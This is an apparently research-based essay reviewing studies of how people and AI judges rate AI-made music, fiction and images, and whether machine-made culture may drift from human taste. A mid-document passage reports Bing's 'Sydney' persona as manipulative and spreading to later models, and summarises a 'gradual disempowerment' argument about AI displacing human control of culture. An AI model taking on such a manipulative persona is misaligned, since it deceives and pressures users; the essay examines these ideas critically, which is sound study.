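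Labels let people act on a preference for human work, and they can influence AI judges even more. In the experiment with Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, labels shifted the models' choices two and a half times as much as people's.

### An illustration with two audiences

A simple model shows how much a machine audience could matter. It is only an illustration, with no data behind it. Suppose a producer chooses a style $s$ between 0, which people like best, and 1, which machines such as recommenders or AI agents favour most. People control a share $h$ of the producer's reward and machines control the rest. Each audience's payment falls with the square of the distance from its ideal:

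$$\text{income} = 1 - h\,s^2 - (1-h)(1-s)^2$$

Income is highest where its slope is zero:

$$-2hs + 2(1-h)(1-s) = 0, \qquad s = 1-h$$

If people control 80% of the reward, the best style is 0.2, close to their ideal. The best style depends on people's share of the reward, $h$, not on the number of machines. Suppose AI agents that choose their own music account for 900 of every 1,000 plays. If every play pays one cent, $h$ is 0.1 and the best style is 0.9. If the service cuts the payment for agents' plays by 99%, $h$ rises to about 0.92 and the best style falls to about 0.08, even though agents still account for 90% of plays.

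Bots without any taste have a different effect. Their payment is the same for every style, so the producer should choose $s = 0$ as long as people pay anything at all. But suppose the producer can also put in effort $e$, which costs $e^2/2$ and raises only what people pay. Income is then

$$h\,(1-s^2+e) + (1-h) - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

and the best effort is $e = h$. If bots control 90% of the reward, the producer puts in a tenth of the effort that an all-human audience would justify. This assumes that bots' income replaces people's, as it does for musicians who share a pot of royalties with fraudsters. If it simply came on top, the return on effort wouldn't change.

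The producer compromises between styles only because the formula squares the distance. If payments fell in direct proportion to distance, the producer would fully match the taste of whichever audience controlled more than half of the reward. A real producer might instead make a song for each audience, since a second one costs almost nothing to generate.

### What people choose when they don't know the author

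In blind tests, whether people prefer human or AI writing depends on who is reading and how the model was trained. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had writers from leading US graduate programmes and three AI models imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages. In one version, the models got only instructions and examples. In another, which covered 30 of the authors, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works.

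| Readers judging quality | Chose AI with instructions only | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | About 27% | 58% |
| General readers | About 57% | 70% |

The first column converts the study's odds ratios into percentages. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that trained writers disliked, and a detector that had recognised 97% of the AI passages recognised 3% afterwards. The fine-tuning taught the model to imitate each author and used no reader ratings, so a model's writing can become more pleasing even if the model isn't trained to please readers. The models date from 2024, and a short passage can't show whether a reader would enjoy a whole novel.

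In an experiment by Porter and Machery, general readers also tended to prefer ChatGPT's poems to those of poets such as Whitman and Dickinson. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, objects that the AI poems contain hardly an original thought and use very few forms. Excluding one that merely copied Chaucer, 42 of the remaining 49 consist of four-line stanzas. But Davis agrees with Porter and Machery that people liked the AI poems because they are easier to understand. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and the human poems were often difficult.

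There is less evidence of this kind for music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 152 people heard four one-minute instrumental clips, two by people and two by AI. They tended to find the human music better at producing the intended emotion but leaned towards preferring the AI music. With so few clips, the result may depend on those particular pieces. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) cites several studies in which people tended to prefer AI-made pictures when they had no label.

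### What a label changes

People usually rate the same work lower when they think AI made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 people read creative writing that they believed was written by a person, an AI model or both. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Believing that AI was involved made the writing seem less authentic, which explained at least part of the drop. The researchers tried changing a story's point of view, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. They ran the experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

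The penalty also applies to pictures. In a study cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), 565 people rated the same paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) used 76 instrumental pieces from the generators Suno and Stable Audio. They randomly assigned 178 listeners to three groups, and each listener rated 18 pieces from 1 to 5.

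| What the group heard about the music | Average liking |
|---|---|
| AI composed it | 2.88 |
| It comes from film soundtracks | 3.18 |
| Some is human and some is AI, so guess which | 2.87 |

Listeners rated music as low when they had to wonder whether a person or an AI composed it as when it was labelled as AI. If listeners to an unlabelled streaming service are equally suspicious, clear labels might help human musicians without further lowering ratings of AI music.

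Stammer and colleagues conclude that listeners' attitudes to AI explain the ratings better than the label does, because the label's effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for attitudes and other personal traits. But the estimated effect fell only from 0.30 to 0.21 points, and its 95% interval (−0.02 to 0.43) still includes the original figure. The choice of generator mattered more, since listeners rated Suno's pieces 0.59 points above Stable Audio's. A company may therefore gain more from better music than it loses by disclosing that AI made it.

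### What people say and what they do

Lower ratings don't necessarily mean lower income. Abel and Johnson gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half thought Brown had written it, and the rest knew ChatGPT had. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Readers had a reason to answer honestly because some would really have to give up the money or do the typing.

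The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. But the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents in what they would pay and by about two seconds in how long they would work. About 37% said they would pay more for human writing, yet even these readers offered about as much for the AI-labelled story as for the other. The experiment could have missed a small effect. It tested only whether people would finish a story they had already started, so a label might still stop them from choosing one.

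Surveys in 2026 found strong opposition to AI music. Wendel reports on a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries that Ipsos ran for Deezer, which already labels AI tracks:

| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| Want labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music | 80% |
| Think fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods | 69% |
| Think AI could reduce creativity in making music | 67% |
| Would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once, from curiosity (streaming users) | 61% |
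| Would like to filter it out (streaming users) | 41% |

In Brazil, 61% of respondents said AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 37% in the United States, where the figure had fallen by 17 points in a year. A survey by the research firm Luminate also found growing discomfort, with net interest in AI music falling from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*.

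Deezer reports that 74% of people in the poll think they have no fully AI-generated music, and that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October had at least one such track. The comparison suggests that many listeners don't recognise AI music, but it can't show how many are mistaken because the figures describe different groups.

Listening figures are also mixed. Barmack reports that fully AI-generated tracks make up about a third of Apple's monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. Yet some openly AI-made acts have reached the Billboard charts. One is Xania Monet, an invented singer whose songs the poet Telisha Jones makes from her own words using Suno. Listeners who object to AI music in general may make exceptions for a song they like or a person whose story they know.

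Average ratings can also hide objections. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books, none of which carried an AI label. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in only 4.4% of these reviews, but in 35% of those for books about generative AI. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. A publisher who looked only at the average rating would see little reason to change anything.

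### When pleasing people serves them badly

A company usually measures what people do in the next few minutes or weeks, which can differ from what they will be glad of later. Someone who tries twelve dull songs before finding a tolerable one may spend more time on a service than someone who plays a favourite twice. A generator that charges per song earns more from a user who needs ten attempts than from one who is happy with the first, at least until the frustrated user leaves. Income from subscription renewals depends more on whether users stay satisfied.

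Novelty can mislead a company in a similar way. Suppose one song gives a listener 8 points of enjoyment at first but loses 20% of its appeal with each play, while another gives 6 points and loses 2%. A listener who hears each song once will prefer the first. By the third play the second is more enjoyable, and after 20 plays it has given about 100 points in total, compared with about 40 for the first. A developer could ask people again after a month, but that is slower and costs more than recording their first choice. The 61% of streaming users who would try AI music once out of curiosity may not want to hear it again.

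Difficult work was at a disadvantage long before AI. Davis recalls an experiment in I. A. Richards's *Practical Criticism* (1929) where students judged 13 poems without knowing who had written them. Some dismissed a sonnet by John Donne, while a sentimental ballad did fairly well. Davis accepts that someone may reasonably prefer a cheerful, shallow poem. The harm comes if software trained on such first reactions offers readers little besides poems of that kind.

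Catering to one average taste can also crowd out other tastes. In the blind comparison of literary passages, general readers' agreement on the quality of human and prompted AI writing was only 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A generator tuned to their average preference would suit many of them badly. Separate models for different tastes are affordable, since fine-tuning on one author and generating a novel's worth of text cost a median of \$81. To make them, companies would still have to expect enough income from each smaller audience.

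### Why people may make less new work

The loops that improved on their first model needed new human work or a reliable check, so a fall in human output could harm future models as well as artists. There are signs of such a fall in images. In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace began to accept labelled AI images in some markets but not others. Goldberg and Lam compared the two kinds of market and found that total production rose by 136% and the number of active artists by 47%, while production without AI fell by 15% (summarised in Ryan Institute, 2026). If people had made nearly all the earlier images without AI, these figures imply that the human share of new images fell to about 36%.

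On Pixiv, a site for anime and manga-style art, illustrators who hadn't adopted AI as a main tool posted less after a well-known image generator launched. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, also found that illustrations received fewer bookmarks, a sign of lost attention. Comic artists cut back less, probably because a comic needs drawings that match closely across panels. Future models might then have fewer new human-made single illustrations to learn from, but still plenty of new comics.

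Human writers may be losing income even where readers prefer their books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon since January 2023. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned only 11% of the revenue. None of the books included a disclosure about AI text. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold.

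Those two figures exaggerate the damage. The sample contains only books released since 2023, so the average book in it got older over time, and older books usually sell less. A fairer comparison counts only each book's earnings from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. By that measure, books without AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. Earnings rose by 35% in the eighth, a group that includes fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived latest and was least common. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking income from human ones, but other differences between genres could also explain it.

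Readers may gain from the same flood of books. Reimers and Waldfogel, in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. Average quality fell, but readers had a larger choice of modestly good books. Authors who were active before language models have also released more books, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). But nearly half of authors now use AI in their work, so these additional books may not give future models more human-written text.

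Paying people for training data might keep them working, but it could also cost them their audience. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, analyse a platform that sells work by two human creators alongside output from an AI trained on it. A creator leaves, and takes her data with her, if her income doesn't cover her costs. Without payment for data, the platform therefore has to price human work so that both creators keep selling. With payment, the weaker creator stays if

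$$\alpha\left(D_L P + \tfrac12 D_{AI}P_{AI}\right) \ge \text{her costs}$$

Here $D_L P$ is the revenue from her own sales, $D_{AI}P_{AI}$ is the revenue from AI output, and $\alpha$ is the share of revenue that goes to creators. If $\alpha$ is 30%, AI output brings in 40,000 euros and her costs are 5,000, she receives 6,000 euros for her data, which is enough for her to stay without selling anything. The platform then raises the price of human work, and AI output takes all her sales. Both creators are better off, but consumers are worse off. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from the company's incentives.

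The model treats the quality of her work as fixed. In practice, if a company split the money equally among thousands of people, someone who worked harder would get almost none of the extra income their effort produced. Paying people according to how much their work improves the AI would reward effort, but Luo and colleagues find that these payments may not be enough to keep people whose work adds little. If the company measured improvement by average quality, those people could include the few who still record accordion waltzes.

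## Whether machine-made work will drift from human taste

The illustration with two audiences assumed that machines have a favourite style that people don't share. If that is true of real systems, machine-made work could become alien, so that people can't follow or enjoy it. Work can also drift by becoming bland, so that most people find it pleasant but few love it, or by exploiting human weaknesses, so that people keep listening and later wish they hadn't. Evidence for one of these outcomes is often evidence against another.

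### How culture could stop depending on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a general argument for divergence. They treat songs, stories, customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread, somewhat as genes do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A cultural variant survives only if something keeps copying it and passing it on.
2. Until now, people have done this work. A variant therefore needed some use or appeal to people, and one that ruined its community usually disappeared along with the community.
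3. AI systems can take over the making, choosing and passing on of culture. They are cheap, they personalise what they make, and they become harder to avoid as more people use them.
4. Variants that AI systems easily understand and transmit will then spread more, whether or not people benefit.
5. Culture may therefore stop serving people, who will have less power to correct it.

The first two steps are historically plausible, though Kulveit and colleagues admit that harmful ideologies have often lasted a long time. The protection for music and fiction is also narrower than that for ways of life. A ruinous ideology can cause a community to collapse but dull songs cannot, so a song has only ever needed to appeal to individual listeners.

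The third step is far along in production but not in consumption. At Deezer, AI tracks make up about half of new uploads but very few plays, and streaming bots usually play tracks from a list their owner wrote.

The fourth step is the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues give no measurements of works that spread because AI systems process them easily. Even if such works spread, they needn't be alien to human taste. Current models handle best what was common in their training data, most of which came from people, so favouring works that models process easily would tend to favour the familiar. Hintze's picture chains, for instance, ended in about 12 stock motifs.

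The paper's main example is "Sydney", a character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Sydney was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and at times manipulative. Users posted the conversations and journalists wrote about them, so the character entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent this.

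Sydney is good evidence that a pattern can pass from one model to others through what people write about it, but much weaker evidence of selection by machines. People spread the conversations because they were startling, and a model trained on text about Sydney can imitate the character just as it can imitate Hamlet. Developers were then able to suppress the character.

### Losing influence and losing the benefits

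Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, human culture may flourish while its share of all culture shrinks. They compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and can reach more people but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. Similarly, accordion players could make better recordings than ever and have almost no influence on what most people hear.

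Absolute disempowerment, in which people no longer understand the culture around them or benefit from it, requires much stronger assumptions than relative disempowerment. The relative kind needs only that machines take over producing and selecting works, even if every song they make suits human listeners. For absolute disempowerment, something must also keep rewarding works that do people no good. Kulveit and colleagues don't point to any AI system that already buys music or books for its own purposes.

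But a work can be bad for people and still earn money from them. AI systems can produce and test variations much faster than human artists, so a company that rewards engagement might find works that exploit human biases before people learn to resist them. This argument doesn't depend on a machine audience, and its premise has more support because platforms already test and tune what they show to hold attention. How much further AI could push this is unknown. The resulting works would fit human psychology very closely rather than seem alien.

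### Signs of a machine taste

Thelot (2026) argues in *Machinic Taste* that a non-human taste is already visible online. Creators first adapted to their audiences, then to the algorithms that decide what audiences see. Thelot's example is the YouTube thumbnail with a big face, a big expression and big text. Bots now add views, likes and comments too, and so influence which pictures spread. Thelot thinks this is making AI pictures stranger, and illustrates the essay with "Shrimp Jesus", an image from Facebook posts that went viral in 2024.

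The essay offers examples rather than measurements, and human taste explains them at least as well. Thelot writes that people see only the small share of AI pictures that drew a human response, which would mean that people responded to Shrimp Jesus. Big faces on thumbnails presumably attract human clicks. Thelot also cites an estimate by the internet company Cloudflare that bots may account for over half of web traffic, but a bot can visit a page without preferring anything on it.

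The critic Henry Oliver found what looks like more direct evidence when he tested a customised ChatGPT that rates poems. He describes the trial in *Will AI have a taste all of its own?*, written for The Common Reader when GPT-4.5 was new. The program gave Emily Dickinson's "The heart asks pleasure first" 95 out of 100, a poem by A. E. Housman 89, and one by William McGonagall, who is famous for bad verse, 61. It then rated an AI imitation of Milton's *Paradise Lost* as highly as the Dickinson, with scores between 92 and 100 for each of seven qualities. The program called the imitation "the work of a major poet", but Oliver considers it a patchwork of clichés.

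Oliver suspects that AI will develop a very different taste from people's, but notes that the program had learned which famous poems are good. It may have been repeating the poems' reputations, which would not help it judge a new poem. A better test would include good and bad unpublished poems by living writers. The program's taste may also have been less like Oliver's than like that of ordinary readers, such as those who preferred ChatGPT's poems in Porter and Machery's experiment.

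OpenAI's models rated Heilig's near-nonsense above plain prose, which makes it a better candidate for writing that models score highly but few people would enjoy. It shows that training on an AI judge could produce work alien to human taste, although a developer who read the results would have good reason to stop.

### Do models agree with one another?

A machine taste can pull artists in one direction only if different models share it. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Models compared pairs of works by the same group, five times in each order. The audio models received only the songs, and the vision models received only the pictures.

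The team measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all models give the same ranking. Its value for random rankings depends on the number of models, $m$, and averages $1/m$. The six audio models would therefore score about 0.17 by chance, and the 28 vision models only about 0.04. To compare them fairly, one can convert $W$ to the average rank correlation between two models:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

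| | Songs | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions tested | 6 | 28 |
| $W$, lowest and highest group | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.47 to 0.77 |
| Average correlation between two models | −0.04 to 0.31 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

The models' preferences were largely similar for videos but only weakly similar for songs. A musician who tailored songs to these audio models would have no consistent target. Many of the vision models were versions of one another, which explains some of the similarity, but models from different companies also had similar preferences.

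Videos that the models collectively ranked higher also seem to get more views. For three of the groups, Wang and colleagues compared the models' combined ranking with the number of YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations were 0.66 for aespa, 0.41 for Twice and 0.36 for IVE, though only aespa's remained statistically significant after a correction for testing three groups. Views are a poor measure of taste because they also depend on fame and promotion, and an expensive video may both rank higher and get more promotion. Still, the results give no sign that the models gave high rankings to videos that people avoid.

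### Beauty as compression

A theory by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gives a reason to expect tastes to diverge as machines become more capable. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes any observer, human or artificial, as trying to store its experiences in as few bits as possible by finding patterns in them. A work is beautiful to an observer if, given what the observer already knows, it has a short description. It is interesting only while the observer is still learning to shorten that description. If $B$ is the beauty of work $D$ to observer $O$ at time $t$, its interestingness is

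$$I(D,O(t)) \propto \frac{\partial B(D,O(t))}{\partial t}$$

Suppose a person and a powerful machine each hear three pieces several times. These made-up figures show how many bits each would need to store a piece before and after learning its patterns:

| Piece | Person | Bits saved | Machine | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop song | 300 → 200 | 100 | 150 → 145 | 5 |
| Twelve-tone piece | 900 → 880 | 20 | 700 → 550 | 150 |
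| Random noise | 1,000 → 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 → 1,000 | 0 |

Schmidhuber gives the example of Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music, whose structure most people find hard to hear, though those who have studied it tend to appreciate it more. He expects artificial observers to differ in the same way, because their computing power would affect what they consider good art. A person might learn most from a pop song and a machine from a twelve-tone piece, while neither would learn anything from noise.

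Research on reading supports the premise that people and large models compress differently. An observer who gives a word probability $p$ needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to store it, which is called the word's surprisal. A word with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/64 takes 6. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so reading times give a rough measure of human surprisal. At first, language models that predicted words better also matched reading times better. But *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reviews evidence that this relationship has reversed, and that larger models and models trained on more data now match reading times less well. One likely reason, given in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), is that large models predict rare words far better than people do.

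These studies measure reading speed rather than enjoyment, and they concern single words rather than plots or melodies. The theory also doesn't fit most current systems. Schmidhuber's observer never stops learning and seeks out whatever teaches it most, but an AI judge's parameters usually stay fixed while it scores works. In the formula, its $B$ never changes, so nothing is interesting to it. It can only prefer works with short descriptions, which resembles AI judges' known preference for predictable text. The theory therefore predicts that a fixed judge will favour familiar work. Alien work would come from a machine built to seek out new patterns, a kind of machine Schmidhuber has proposed since 1990.

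### What keeps machine-made work close to people

Generative models learn mostly from human works, many developers tune them on human choices, and people pay for most of what the models produce. Haverals and Martin found that AI judges have even picked up the human bias against work labeled as AI-generated, and show it more strongly than people do.

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that these ties to people lead to kitsch, which looks like art but aims at mass appeal. They use three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka: kitsch relies on stock emotions, presents its subject in a conventional and instantly recognisable way, and adds little to what people already associate with that subject. A model that learns to predict the next word will favour conventional wording, and preference training rewards whatever most raters like.

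The team tested this with ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a premise, then wrote a new story from that premise alone. One human story follows a drunk father on a park bench with "nothing and no one left to return to". The AI version ends with a father resolving to change in memory of his dead daughter. In the main study, 101 people chose the definition of kitsch they most agreed with, then compared pairs of stories without knowing who had written them.

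| Chosen definition of kitsch | Judged the AI story kitschier |
|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85% |
| Easy to take in | 71% |
| Niche taste | 42% |
| Bad art | 32% |

Only the first two definitions match the academic ones, so the result depends on accepting those. Whatever their definition, people tended to enjoy the AI stories more, choosing them in 67% of comparisons. Among those who defined kitsch as easy to take in, 80% preferred the AI story when they had judged it kitschier, and 52% preferred it when they had judged the human story kitschier.

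The study covers only ten pairs and one model from 2024, so it can't show how all models write. But it fits other evidence that AI writing tends to be conventional and that many readers like it. Such writing drifts from what critics value towards what most people enjoy at first reading.

The ties that keep machine-made work close to human taste could weaken if developers replaced human raters with AI judges, if new human works made up a smaller share of training data, or if AI agents controlled much of the money spent on culture. The argument that machine-made work won't drift is therefore stronger for current systems than for later ones.

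### Art beyond people and art for machines

Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, agrees that averaging human preferences tends to produce kitsch, but thinks machines could eventually create forms of beauty too complex for people. The results might resemble Schönberg's music or James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which only a minority of trained listeners or readers enjoy. A machine could then simplify its work for human audiences, as a chess program can lower its level to suit its opponent.

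The comparison with chess is imperfect because taste, as Arielli points out, has no single standard. A chess program is better than a person because it wins under rules that both sides accept. A piece of music can be too hard for people to follow without being better than what they enjoy. Simplifying it may also remove whatever made it worth hearing, whereas a weakened chess program still plays a proper game.

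Human and machine taste may also differ because people have bodies. Arielli draws on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people understand the world by moving and acting in it. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) similarly contrasts human aesthetic values, which develop in a body, with those that a model learns from text. For example, a model's training text may describe a waltz as good to dance to, but the model has never danced one. This is a reason to expect models to misjudge human taste, but it doesn't give them tastes of their own.

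In an essay for Nautilus, the artist Hideki Nakazawa argues that a machine makes fine art only if it works for its own sake and by its own aesthetic standards. Otherwise, he argues, it is doing commercial art for a programmer. He helped curate an exhibition in Okinawa whose four categories combined human or machine art with human or machine aesthetics. No existing machine work qualified as machine art with machine aesthetics, so the curators filled that category with drawings that chimpanzees and a bonobo had made without any reward.

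According to Nakazawa, a machine would first have to set its own goals, then come to value for its own sake something that had been only a means to an end, as people came to value beauty apart from its role in attracting a partner. He thinks machines have already taken the first step. In an experiment by Kenji Doya's team, small robots built from smartphones had to find chargers to keep running and exchange programs with other robots to pass on their own. Some stopped charging and chased other robots, though nobody had programmed them to. But a robot that chases others gets more chances to exchange programs, so the behaviour may still have served the goal the researchers had built in.

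If Nakazawa is right about what machine art requires, bots and recommenders are not yet an audience for it. People can still make art for machine judges, as musicians already do when they write for a streaming service's recommender. Arielli thinks people might sometimes experiment more this way, because they would be less afraid of embarrassment.

### When human taste moves too

If people come to like what machines make, as in the simulations by Wei and colleagues, no gap may ever appear. Suppose AI-made music moves one step a year away from what people like today, and each year people's taste closes half the gap between itself and the music. If $g_t$ is the gap after $t$ years, then

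$$g_{t+1} = \tfrac12\,(g_t+1)$$

After 20 years, the music is 20 steps from where it started, but listeners' taste has never been more than one step behind it, and they would still rate it highly. Someone who had kept the original taste would be 20 steps away.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) defines its title term as a process in which AI systems gradually take over how communities make, choose, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and people can no longer recognise what has happened. A change in culture can be harder to notice than the loss of a job because it can also change the values people would use to judge it. The paper calls this the reflexivity problem.

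The danger is real in principle, but the argument could easily become impossible to test. If complaints count as evidence of harm and contentment as evidence that people's taste has been captured, no observation can count against the argument. At present people do complain, as Deezer's poll on AI music showed.

A change in taste also isn't necessarily a loss. Nakazawa recalls that famous artists and writers, including Guy de Maupassant, opposed the Eiffel Tower because they found its plain, calculated design hideous. Most people now find it beautiful, and few would say that engineers imposed this taste on them.

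Sahoo proposes an index of human influence on culture that combines four measures: how much of the culture people consume is human-made, how much people decide what gets distributed, how much they interact with other people rather than AI, and how varied AI-made culture is. The last of these compares the variety (Shannon entropy) of AI output, $S_{AI}$, with that of human work, $S_{base}$:

$$\pi_d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{S_{AI}}{S_{base}}\right)$$

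If human songs are spread evenly over 16 styles, their entropy is 4 bits. If AI songs are spread evenly over only four, theirs is 2 bits, and the score is 0.5. If human musicians then copy the AI songs and narrow to the same four styles, the score rises to 1, although 12 styles have vanished. Sahoo recognises that the human baseline could shrink and suggests resetting it. Using an archive of older music as the baseline would work better here, but even then AI songs in 16 new styles would score 1.

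The other three measures track influence rather than quality. A town would score low on them even if it adored AI-made music, and could score high while putting up with dull human-made music. The measures could therefore detect relative disempowerment but couldn't show that anyone was worse off. Sahoo accepts that a community might freely choose AI culture and sees no fully satisfactory way to resolve this.

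Other evidence could support the claim that people had lost something. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even if culture shapes what people want, researchers can study how it affects their welfare. If a new kind of music led people to sleep less, lose money or lose friends, for example, their liking it wouldn't prove that they were better off. People who know both the old and the new music well can also compare them better than people who know only one. If most of them preferred the old music, and newcomers came to agree after spending time with both, the change would look like a loss.

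The range of what people enjoy matters too. Someone who learns to hear the structure of twelve-tone music may still like pop songs, so their taste has broadened. If listeners who grew up on AI music could no longer sit through anything slower or stranger, their taste would have narrowed, even if they greatly enjoyed what was left. Showing that AI music was the cause would require comparing them with similar listeners who had heard less of it, since tastes also change for other reasons.

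### Observations that would distinguish the views

Researchers could track human and machine taste by having people and several AI models rank the same works, then repeating this with each new generation of models. The pairwise method that Wang's team used on music videos would suit this well, with human rankings in place of view counts. The works should carry no labels and should include new, unpublished human pieces, so that models can't rely on reputations. Researchers should reuse some works from year to year and keep the original human ratings as a record of earlier taste.

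They would also have to allow for inconsistent ratings. A rater's reliability is the correlation between two sets of ratings of the same works. A standard correction estimates how closely the underlying preferences agree:

$$r_{corrected} = \frac{r_{observed}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of people}\times\text{reliability of model}}}$$

Suppose people's average ratings have a reliability of 0.8. An older model with a reliability of 0.5 has a correlation of 0.40 with them, and a newer model with a reliability of 0.9 has a correlation of 0.45. After correcting for unreliability, the correlations are 0.63 for the older model and 0.53 for the newer one. The newer model's taste has therefore moved away from people's, and its uncorrected correlation is higher only because its ratings are more consistent.

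| Result over several generations of models | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Models agree more with one another and less with people | A shared machine taste |
| Models disagree with people and with one another | Errors particular to each model |
| People and models like the same works, but the works grow more alike | Bland work |
| People choose works at once but regret the choice a month later | Work that exploits weaknesses |
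| Current listeners approve, but the works no longer match earlier taste | Human taste moving with the output |

A training experiment would test whether AI judges' taste changes what gets made. A developer could take two copies of one music generator and retrain them for several rounds, one on AI judges' choices and the other on people's. Listeners and AI judges who had played no part in the training would then compare the songs without knowing which copy had made them. If these AI judges increasingly favoured the first copy while the listeners increasingly favoured the second, training on AI judges' choices would be moving the music away from human taste. If the listeners liked both equally, comparing the songs again a month later could show whether they had tired of one copy's songs more than the other's.
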